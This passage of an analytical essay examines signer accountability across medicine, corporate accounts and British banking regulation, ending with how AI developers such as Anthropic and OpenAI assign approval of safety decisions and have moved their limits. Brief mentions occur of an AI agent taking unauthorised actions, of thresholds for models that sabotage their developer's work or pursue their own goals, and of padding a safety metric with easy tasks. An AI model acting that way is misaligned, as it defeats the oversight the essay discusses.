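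A stricter threshold alone should have found more cancers, so the effect of American lawsuits on the threshold probably doesn't fully explain this. We can use the signal detection model from earlier to estimate roughly how many more. Suppose British radiologists recall 7% of healthy women and catch 85% of cancers.

| Radiologists | Healthy women recalled | Cancers caught | Distance *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
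| British, in this example | 7% | 85% | 2.5 |
| Equally accurate, with a stricter threshold | 14% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Twice the false alarms, with no more cancers caught | 14% | 85% | 2.1 |

The real comparison looks more like the bottom row. American radiologists may well have had a stricter threshold, but they also seem to have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or to have worked under conditions that made the distinction harder.

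There are several possible reasons. Smith-Bindman told CBS News that British specialists receive organised training on which signs deserve a recall, and that those who fall below a minimum standard face extra scrutiny. American radiologists also had to continue their education, but their courses almost never dealt with recall or detection rates. The researchers also pointed to Britain's centralised screening programme, according to Scientific American's *Doctors Conduct More Breast Cancer Tests But Don't Detect More Cancer*.

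Elmore and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared North American screening programmes with those elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice fears may initiate more false-positive mammograms in North America* reports that they listed differences in the women screened, the procedure and the definition of an abnormal mammogram, as well as malpractice and financial concerns. North American programmes reported a higher percentage of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts, so the extra recalls may have found some disease that a simple comparison of cancer rates would hide.

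British radiologists were also accountable, and their training addressed both missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. That may partly explain why they recalled fewer women without missing more cancers. The comparison can't prove this, because too many other things differed between the two countries.

Elmore's team tried to isolate the effect of malpractice fears by studying radiologists within the United States. They surveyed 124 radiologists and compared their answers with their actual recall rates. According to the Radiological Society of North America, 76.4% were concerned about malpractice, 72.4% said this concern led them to recommend more imaging, and 58.5% said it led them to recommend more biopsies. But radiologists who worried more did not have higher recall rates.

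This could mean that the radiologists were wrong about their own behaviour, or that the study had too few calm radiologists to compare with the worried ones. One of the researchers said in AuntMinnie's *Part II* that nobody had described themselves as unconcerned, and that most had high recall rates. If nearly all radiologists in a country fear malpractice claims, that fear could raise recall rates across the country without explaining why one radiologist recalls more women than another. The radiologists also thought that malpractice concerns influenced their colleagues more than themselves, so some may have underestimated their own fear.

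Two studies of other tests and admissions point towards stricter thresholds. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments in American states with more malpractice claims admitted more patients whose chest pain was probably harmless. But both rates fell between 2008 and 2017, so other changes over the decade could explain part of the association. Kim and Li (2024) found that after malpractice litigation in China, a smaller share of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans detected anything wrong, because the number of scans that found nothing increased. This is good evidence that doctors had begun ordering scans on weaker suspicion.

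### Named surgeons and the patients they avoid

Lawsuits arise from only a small fraction of cases, but in the early 1990s New York State began to expose surgeons to public judgment on every heart bypass they performed. The state was already publishing hospitals' death rates, and it released individual surgeons' rates too after the newspaper Newsday went to court for the data.

The state adjusted for how ill each surgeon's patients were, using the formula

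adjusted rate = (actual death rate / expected death rate) × state average.

If 3% of a surgeon's patients died, the state expected 4% to die given their age and illnesses, and the state average was 3%, the surgeon's adjusted rate was 2.25%. In principle, this adjustment removes the reason to refuse very sick patients, but a surgeon may notice that a patient is frailer than the recorded data show. For a surgeon who performs 100 bypasses a year, one additional death raises the unadjusted rate by one percentage point.

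*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But this rate leaves out patients whom surgeons declined to operate on. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which also published surgeons' results, and 63% said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

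*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) included the missing patients by following elderly people who had heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack. It compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after publication. Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons were selecting healthier patients. Heart-attack patients as a whole ended up with higher costs and worse health, and the sickest suffered most.

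Peterson and colleagues (1998) had reached a more favourable conclusion about New York. They found that elderly patients there did not become more likely to leave the state for a bypass, and that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationally. This is evidence against a mass refusal of patients, and it suggests that surgery improved. However, death rates after surgery exclude people who never had an operation, so the broader sample used by Dranove and colleagues is the better test of whether patients were harmed when surgeons avoided them.

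British surgeons seem to have avoided fewer patients, if any. Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2007) studied 25,730 bypass operations in north-west England over eight years, during which results became public. The death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, even though patients' predicted risk rose from 3.0% to 3.5%. Part of that rise could be due to surgeons recording illnesses more thoroughly once the figures mattered to them. The study also covered only patients who had surgery, and it had no comparison region where results stayed private.

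Lawsuits can produce avoidance too. In *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, Fang, Li and Xiang (2025) linked records of malpractice suits in a Chinese city to health insurance claims. After a suit, doctors rejected more high-risk patients, performed less surgery and ordered more tests, and their patients did no better. Doctors in departments the suit did not name also reacted. The effects disappeared within ten weeks. Doctors responded about equally whether the hospital won or lost, and far more strongly to violent attacks on colleagues, so Fang and colleagues attribute the response mainly to fear rather than money. Kim and Li found more excess testing at hospitals that lost in court, so the verdict may matter for some decisions.

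The doctors in that city became both stricter and more evasive. A test protects a doctor who fears missing a disease, and it rarely harms the patient enough to bring a lawsuit. Surgery may be a very sick patient's best chance, but if it fails, the death goes on the surgeon's record. Doctors therefore tend to order tests on weaker suspicion when they could be punished for missing a disease, and they have a reason to leave a hard case to somebody else when a bad outcome would count against them. Okafor could likewise avoid a hard case by declining to review the insurer's riskiest agent. Her record would look better, but the agent might go into use under a manager who knew less about it, or with no named signer.

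## Executives who certify accounts or answer for a bank's risks

The chief executive of a large company signs accounts that summarise millions of transactions, almost none of which they have seen. Unlike a surgeon, who can examine a patient before deciding whether to operate, the executive can vouch only for the people and procedures that produced the figures. Anyone who signs for a large AI system will often be in the same position.

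The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires named executives to certify their company's accounts. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, makes each named executive at a bank or insurer answer for a particular part of the firm.

### What American executives certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals, including the one that brought down the energy company Enron. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign a certificate for every quarterly and annual report, confirming that they have reviewed it and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no seriously misleading statement and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. They must design these controls so that important information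 reaches them, and must tell the auditors about any serious weakness.

Section 906 requires a separate certificate. An executive who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

An executive who signs false accounts in good faith hasn't committed this crime, even if a more careful person would have found the error. Checking can increase an executive's risk of liability, because it is a crime to sign after finding a problem but may not be one to sign without having checked. The duty to design controls that bring problems to the executive's attention partly counters this. American courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

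That can be difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial over these certificates. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, and some of them testified that he had known about it. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

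### Signatures beneath the signature

An executive who can't check the accounts personally can ask other people to vouch for their parts. This practice, called sub-certification, spread through large companies after 2002. Before the chief executive signs, division heads and their finance managers sign statements that their figures are right and that they have reported any problems. Some collect similar statements from the people below them.

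A manager who knows about a problem must then either report it or lie in writing. Sub-certification does less about problems that nobody has noticed. Suppose a company has 40 divisions, and each division head has a 2% chance in any quarter of signing for figures that contain a serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 statements is wrong is

1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup> = 55%.

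For this to fall to 5%, each division head could be wrong only about once in 780 quarters. The chief executive would receive 40 clean statements at either error rate.

The statements also protect the person who collects them, because they are good evidence that she didn't know of any problem. Suppose Okafor asks the test engineer to sign a statement that the agent's tests resembled its real work. If the engineer runs better tests before signing, the insurer's customers benefit. If the engineer signs without changing the tests, the only effect is that Okafor has somebody to blame. An outsider who saw only the signed statement couldn't tell whether the tests had improved.

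### The sworn statements of 2002

A month before the Act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. Each company had annual revenue above $1.2 billion, and 688 of them had a deadline of 14 August 2002. If investors had doubted a company's accounts, a sworn statement should have raised its share price.

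Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied those 688 companies and found no significant price reaction, whether a company certified or failed to do so. They called certification a "non-event". Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, explains that investors may have learned so little because more than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were already bankrupt or had well-known accounting problems.

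Hirtle then looked separately at 40 companies that own banks, since outsiders may find it especially hard to judge what a bank's loans are worth. She compared each share's return around certification with the return one would expect from the movement of the whole market:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × R<sub>m</sub>),

where R is the share's return, R<sub>m</sub> is the market's, and *a* and *b* come from the share's past behaviour. If *a* is 0, *b* is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.2%. If it rises by 2%, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

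Hirtle estimates that certification raised the banks' share prices by 0.85% to 1% in total. Only banks that certified at least five days early had significant gains on the day they certified, perhaps because the first few certificates settled most of the doubts about the others. The gains were larger for banks that were harder for outsiders to judge. Analysts' profit forecasts for the banks also varied less in the following year.

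Investors' fear of a small chance of very bad news could explain a gain of this size. If they thought a bank had a 5% chance of failing to certify, and that its shares would then lose 20% of their value, certification would remove an expected loss of 5% × 20% = 1%. A sworn signature can evidently reassure people who find an organisation hard to judge. But all 40 banks certified, and much of what they certified was already public, so the price rise is weak evidence that the order made accounts more accurate.

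### Cautious accounts and postponed research

Accounts that executives prepared after 2002 are a better test of whether certification changed their behaviour. Reported profit depends partly on judgment. For example, if customers owe a company $100 million and it raises its estimate of the share they will never pay from 3% to 5%, its reported profit falls by $2 million.

In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006), Lobo and Zhou compared company accounts from before and after the certification requirement and found that reporting became more conservative. Discretionary adjustments added less to profit than before, and companies became quicker to record losses than gains.

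Fear of punishment could explain this result, because an executive is much more likely to be sued or prosecuted for inflating profit than for understating it. The signers in effect moved towards a stricter limit. But stricter accounts aren't necessarily more accurate, and an investor who sees an understated profit may sell shares for less than they are worth.

Managers can also reach a profit target without touching the estimates. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that manipulation through accounting estimates grew until 2002 and fell after the Act, while manipulation through real business decisions had been declining and then increased. A company that is $2 million short of its target might postpone $2 million of research. This could harm the company more than a generous estimate of unpaid bills, but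 the accounts would be correct, so the executives could truthfully certify them.

Okafor would have a similar option. Suppose she must certify that the insurer's agent takes no more than one unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks, but it has taken 10 in 5,000 difficult claims, twice the limit. If she also gives the agent 10,000 simple address changes and it takes no unauthorised actions in them, the overall rate falls to 0.67 per 1,000. Her certificate would be true even though the people making difficult claims would be no safer.

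It is hard to say how much of the change in accounts came from the signatures, because the same Act also created a new regulator for auditors, limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and strengthened the board committees that oversee audits. Section 404 required companies to assess their internal controls and have outside experts review them. Prosecutors were also pursuing several well-known executives at the time, so companies might have become more cautious without any new law. The ideal study would compare companies whose executives had to certify with similar companies whose executives did not, but the Act imposed certification on all listed companies at almost the same time.

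### Who lost their job after an error

Companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors were temporarily exempt from Section 404, and the exemption later became permanent. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, used this cut-off to study 410 companies that announced corrections to their published accounts between 1997 and 2006. They recorded whether each company replaced its chief executive within a year of the announcement.

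After the Act, companies covered by section 404 became 26% less likely to replace their chief executive, while exempt companies became 45% more likely to do so. If the starting rate were 20 in 100, for example, these changes would lead to rates of about 15 and 29. There was no such effect for finance chiefs, although they control the accounts more directly.

Pozner and colleagues argue that having to meet a demanding legal standard makes a company look trustworthy, so its board has less need to dismiss the chief executive to show that it takes an error seriously. A company exempt from the standard needs a more visible gesture. If they are right, a strict regime can shield chief executives from some of the consequences it was meant to impose. An AI company with an impressive safety process might likewise find it easier to keep the executive who approved a harmful system.

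The study doesn't test the effect of signing, because chief executives in both groups had to certify their accounts. The timing is also a problem, because the larger companies did not have to file their first reports under section 404 until late 2004, more than two years after the Act. For much of the study, they would have been benefiting from a requirement they had not yet met. Pozner and colleagues argue that merely being subject to the law could be enough. But closer attention to controls may also have led the larger companies to correct a larger number of minor errors that no board would dismiss anyone for.

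### Named bankers and reasonable steps

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In 2013, it recommended making one person answerable for each major risk.

The resulting regime has two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she answers for. Each firm keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that a regulator can look for gaps. The head of operations, for example, answers for internal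 operations and technology. Firms must also make somebody responsible for matters such as outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers.

Senior managers have needed a regulator's approval before starting work. Their employers must certify every year that a much larger group of staff below them, who could do significant harm, are fit for their jobs.

An American executive certifies a particular set of accounts, whereas a British senior manager answers for an area of work, whether or not he or she signed anything. The test is whether the manager took reasonable steps to control that area. In applying it, the PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity, and whether the manager properly arranged, managed and monitored any delegated work. This is process accountability, and unlike section 906, it can apply to a manager who didn't know about a problem.

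Parliament originally planned to go further. Under a 2013 law, if a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government abandoned this reversal of the burden of proof in October 2015, before the regime began. Regulators now have to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

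Suppose 100 managers each have a breach in their area. Seventy of them took reasonable steps, but 20 of the 70 have no records to prove it. The other 30 were careless and cannot show otherwise, but the regulator can prove its case against only 15 of them. Under the abandoned rule, the regulator could punish 50 managers, 20 of them wrongly. Under the present rule, it can punish 15 of the careless managers, and the other 15 escape.

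In this example, taking care would have cut a manager's chance of punishment from 100% to 29% under the abandoned rule, and cuts it from 50% to zero under the present one. The abandoned rule would therefore have given managers more reason to take care. But it would also have given them a strong reason to spend time on paperwork, because whether a careful manager was punished would have depended entirely on the records.

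### How rarely regulators punish anyone

Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 people. Most of the cases it had completed by then concerned standards that predated the regime. The PRA oversaw about 7,850 senior manager posts, so even if everyone it investigated had held one, a manager's chance of investigation would have been about 0.07% a year, or 2% over a 30-year career. The FCA runs its own investigations, so the full risk is higher, but it is probably far below an American doctor's risk of being sued. Firms reported 16 cases of disciplinary action against senior managers in about four and a half years, a number the PRA called modest.

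In 2018, Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, became the first person punished under the regime. He had tried to identify a whistleblower who wrote letters criticising a Barclays employee. According to Mondaq, he paid a £642,000 fine and had to give back £500,000 of his bonus. The case concerned his own conduct, so other managers could learn little from it about how closely they had to supervise their staff.

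The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, is closer to AI sign-off. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers then had trouble using their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier running the system, and in particular that it obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The supplier had confirmed its readiness in writing, but the PRA expected Abarca to check whether that confirmation was justified. A manager who only collects signed assurances from subordinates could fall short of the same standard.

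The legal scholar Eleanore Hickman (2023) is concerned that the regulators are wasting a potentially effective regime. She points out that the FCA gets more money for its effort by pursuing companies, which are richer and less likely to take it personally. The regime may therefore not deter bankers who stand to gain a great deal from excessive risks. She accepts that the small number of cases could also mean that the regime has prevented misconduct. The number of cases alone can't show which explanation is right.

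Interviews give some support to the more favourable explanation. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025) reports interviews with people who had implemented the regime or were subject to it. The lack of enforcement seemed to matter little to them, except as a signal. But compliance staff and managers who agree to an interview may be more conscientious than the bankers Hickman worried about.

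Managers may also feel accountable without any investigation. After important meetings, PRA supervisors increasingly write to the firm to ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. Sam Woods, who led the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask who was "on the hook" for each of its priorities. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A manager who regularly has to explain a risk to a well-informed supervisor is in a situation close to the one Lerner and Tetlock found most helpful, but usually knows what the supervisor wants to hear.

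### Whether managers became more careful

For its evaluation, the PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied.

| What firms reported | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| The regime has improved behaviour in the industry | 96% |
| It has improved handovers between managers | 94% |
| It has made the industry more averse to risk | About half |
| It has not made any senior post hard to fill | 83% |

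Among senior managers, 94% thought behaviour had improved. The PRA advises some caution about these answers because a regulator was questioning firms it regulates.

Bank employees had less reason to flatter the regulator. In an independent staff survey described by the Financial Services Culture Board, 66% agreed in 2019 that their leaders took responsibility, especially if things went wrong. That was eight percentage points more than in 2016, and no other answer changed by more. Most of the gain came in the first year. This fits Hickman and Brener's interviews, in which people recalled that firms "went into over-drive" in 2016 and that the regulators' attention later moved elsewhere.

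The regime may not have caused all of the change in culture. In 2019 the FCA published a review based on interviews with 45 people, whose answers it did not check against documents. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, many interviewees attributed the change to work that had begun before the regime. The review also found that firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business (McKee, Whittaker and Ogston, 2019). Firms may therefore have reported few breaches partly because they failed to recognise them.

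### Less risk, more records

UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, surveyed almost 60 senior managers at more than 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious. Jones quotes its report as describing "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk". UK Finance found less evidence of the same change among people below the senior managers.

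Neither survey can show whether this caution was useful. Finding out whether bankers had become better judges of risk or only stricter would require comparing the loans they refused with the loans that failed. The PRA's question was also about the whole industry, so each firm was partly describing its competitors. Some of the firms that reported more caution said this was because they weren't sure what records the regulators expected. In Calfee and Craswell's model, an uncertain standard can make people more cautious.

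Evidence from the United States is similar. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, found that after the Act, American companies invested less and held more cash relative to companies in Britain and Canada. The foreign comparison helps to rule out worldwide changes in business conditions, but it can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the Act's other provisions. Less investment could also mean either fewer reckless projects or fewer good ones.

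The evidence on record-keeping is clearer. Hickman and Brener's interviewees all appeared to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about culture and professionalism. Some managers in the trade association's survey complained that the changes had led firms to focus on recording decisions and actions instead of on culture as a whole, as UK Finance's *SMCR* acknowledges. Managers also worried about what "reasonable steps" meant in their daily work, according to UK Finance's *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime*.

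Records can be useful. If Okafor leaves the insurer and has noted why she chose a limit of one in 1,000 and which tests she distrusted, her successor will know where to look for problems. If she wrote the file mainly to satisfy an investigator, she might leave out her doubts, since an investigator would quote those against her first. In Britain, 94% of firms reported better handovers, which suggests that at least some of the paperwork there is useful.

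### Declining the job

A minority of firms had difficulty filling these posts, but the large-scale shortage of willing candidates that some people had feared before the regime began did not occur. A few of those firms singled out the posts of head of operations and chief risk officer. Of the British posts, holding one of these is the most like signing for the safety of an AI system, because the holders answer for a very wide range of other people's work. A few firms also thought fewer people were willing to become non-executive directors, who sit on the board without running the business.

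Firms found it hard to recruit from outside finance, particularly people with digital skills, but such people were in demand everywhere. The PRA had no figures to show whether the regime had put off outsiders. A survey of firms will also miss people who never applied. Concerns about recruitment and retention came up again in Hickman and Brener's more recent interviews.

Several people told the PRA that firms might be tempted to play safe by replacing a senior manager with somebody from a similar background. The regulators' approval process gave firms some reason to do this. In the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications and withdrew 98, and the PRA had never formally rejected anyone. A firm that wants to avoid an awkward withdrawal might well choose a familiar kind of candidate. That would be the same preference for customary choices that leads a signer to copy other firms'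 limits. It could leave a bank with fewer people likely to question how things are done.

The American studies of certification covered share prices, accounts and dismissals, but did not count executives who turned down a job because they would have had to sign.

### Fewer certificates from 2027

The British government and both regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. They began consulting in July 2025, and the regulators confirmed a first set of modest changes in April 2026. Most of these took effect on 24 April, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026). For example, firms now have up to 12 weeks to submit an application for a senior manager.

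The larger changes need a new law. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government decided to remove the annual certification of less senior staff from legislation and let the regulators design a lighter replacement. A significant majority of the 58 consultation responses favoured this. Firms with many certified staff said the yearly renewals required thousands of assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Many respondents were firms that bear the cost of certification, so these criticisms are to be expected. A small minority argued that certification supports a sense of individual accountability below the top level, where the trade association had found the least change.

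On 22 October 2026, the regulators published detailed proposals that would end formal certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Their employers would still have to check that they were competent and suitable. The FCA expects the whole package to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about £1,650 for each person who would no longer need a certificate.

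For some senior posts, firms would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that this could let in unsuitable people. Some of the 98 withdrawals in 2020 may have been of candidates who would have failed, so approval may achieve more than the record of no formal rejections suggests. The FCA accepts that the change could leave it with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm.

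Senior managers, including those a firm appoints by notification, would keep their personal duty to take reasonable steps. The regulators are accepting responses until 22 January 2027 and expect to publish final rules in the first half of that year. The bill that would allow the changes had passed the House of Lords and was still before the House of Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

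## Who signs at AI developers, and how their limits have moved

British banks must record in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, whereas AI developers choose for themselves who approves a safety decision. Few give the job to one named officer. Their published policies show who has that power. The companies have rewritten these policies several times since 2023, so comparing versions also shows whether the limits became stricter or looser.

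### Anthropic's two signers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's experts assess the dangers of its models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

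Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, receives reports of breaches, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Unlike engineers who seal drawings, who rarely also draft the building code, the people who apply Anthropic's limits also interpret them and propose new ones.

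The board and the trust normally learn of an approval afterwards. They must approve a report themselves only if marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous, plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Requiring their approval makes sense here because the argument is easy to apply too broadly. But the policy doesn't say who decides what counts as a major role. If the officer makes that judgment, the two signers decide for themselves when they need anyone else's approval.

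The signers face some scrutiny. At least 200 employees see the full report. Staff can report breaches anonymously and take a complaint about the officer to a board member. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The policy sets no personal penalty for a bad approval.

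### OpenAI and the other large developers

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which can range from approving a release to running more tests or adding stronger protections. The company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that leadership can also decide without the group, and that the board can reverse a decision. People who are also responsible for the company's commercial success therefore make the final decision on an ordinary release, rather than an officer whose main job is safety.

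In its section on who is responsible for managing risk, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code of practice. Seven parties can propose changes to the framework, including the head of preparedness, the general counsel and the chief information security officer. The legal department runs the process, and two boards see important changes "for oversight". The framework does not identify any one person to ask why a limit changed.

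The next table is based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's current documents and, for the other three developers, on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined in late 2025.

| Developer | Who makes the case | Who approves | Who else can intervene | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if the case relies on marginal risk | Applying and vouching; the same two people propose new limits |
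| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board committee, which can reverse a decision | Applying; the group also approves threat models, which is close to setting |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, in a safety case | An "appropriate governance function" | No clear board role | Applying |
| Meta | Staff and leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | No clear board role | Applying |
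| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | No clear board role | Unclear |

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with the less specific phrase in the table. Some less prominent developers give more detail than the leading ones. Microsoft delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a four-member board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, two other heads of department and its general counsel.

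### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% if it covered the point moderately well, and 100% if it could hardly be better. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

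One criterion was whether the company had an executive risk officer. Eight companies scored 0%. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% for roles that somewhat resembled one, and Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The median was 0% and the mean was 12.5%. Anthropic lost marks because its policy left unclear whether the officer makes the decisions or challenges the people who do. Version 3.4 of the policy is clearer, since it has the officer approve those decisions.

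Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but nobody had yet published a good way to define how much risk is acceptable.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises would score well. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is sensible. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the third-highest-scoring framework, G42's. But they publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check it.

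The scores are a rough test of whether clearer responsibility goes with clearer limits. Across the twelve companies, the correlation between the governance score and the score for analysing and evaluating risk is about 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few companies. Anthropic, the only company with a dedicated officer, had by far the highest governance score, at 49%, but its limits were not the most precise. It scored 21% on risk analysis, behind OpenAI and Meta and level with Google DeepMind and xAI.

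### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, a set of security controls and filters meant mainly to stop people using a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them, though it had not concluded that it had.

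OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence", according to its governance framework. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and in August it reasoned the same way about Astra.

A signer who feared blame for a disaster might behave like this, but so might anyone who weighed the costs calmly. With *M* and *F* again standing for the costs of a miss and a false alarm (here, unneeded safeguards), safeguards that would prevent the harm are worth adding when the probability of danger, *p*, is high enough:

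p > F / (M + F).

At the earlier ratio of 90 to 1, *p* has to exceed only 1/91, about 1.1%. A company that waited until danger was more likely than not would wait far too long. "We cannot rule it out" is close to the right test for a severe harm, so the signers' use of it doesn't suggest that they were protecting themselves.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

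Anthropic also loosened its ASL-3 security standard around the time of its strict decision. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring the standard to cover sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company needed to meet it.

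### Limits that loosened as they began to bind

Anthropic's first policy, in force from September 2023 to October 2024, is a small example of how fear of a breach might loosen a limit. It required tests at least every three months. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that its most recent tests had been three days late. The new policy extended the interval to six months. The company also admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale, and the new policy dropped that figure.

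Anthropic had respectable reasons for both changes. Quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and nobody could yet predict a model's abilities precisely enough to justify a sixfold margin. It judged that none of the lapses had posed much risk to safety. The company may have learned that its rules were badly designed, or it may have preferred rules that it would not break, and the episode fits both explanations equally well. A company that treated a three-day delay less severely might have kept the three-month rule and recorded the exception.

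A more important limit was AI R&D-4, a threshold in the 2025 policy that a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of entry-level AI researchers. Anthropic would then have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". On 24 February, it replaced the whole policy.

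The current version sets a much higher threshold for automated research. A model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, a factor of 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that it is not enough for AI to double the pace relative to what it would have been without AI. If progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to 9, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic argues that such a trend may just continue, but the company wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

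Anthropic's staff now have to explain more, but fewer findings oblige the company to stop, so the change is only partly a loosening. The new policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the work of the company that relies on them, and this threshold covers much of what AI R&D-4 was for. Anthropic had also promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

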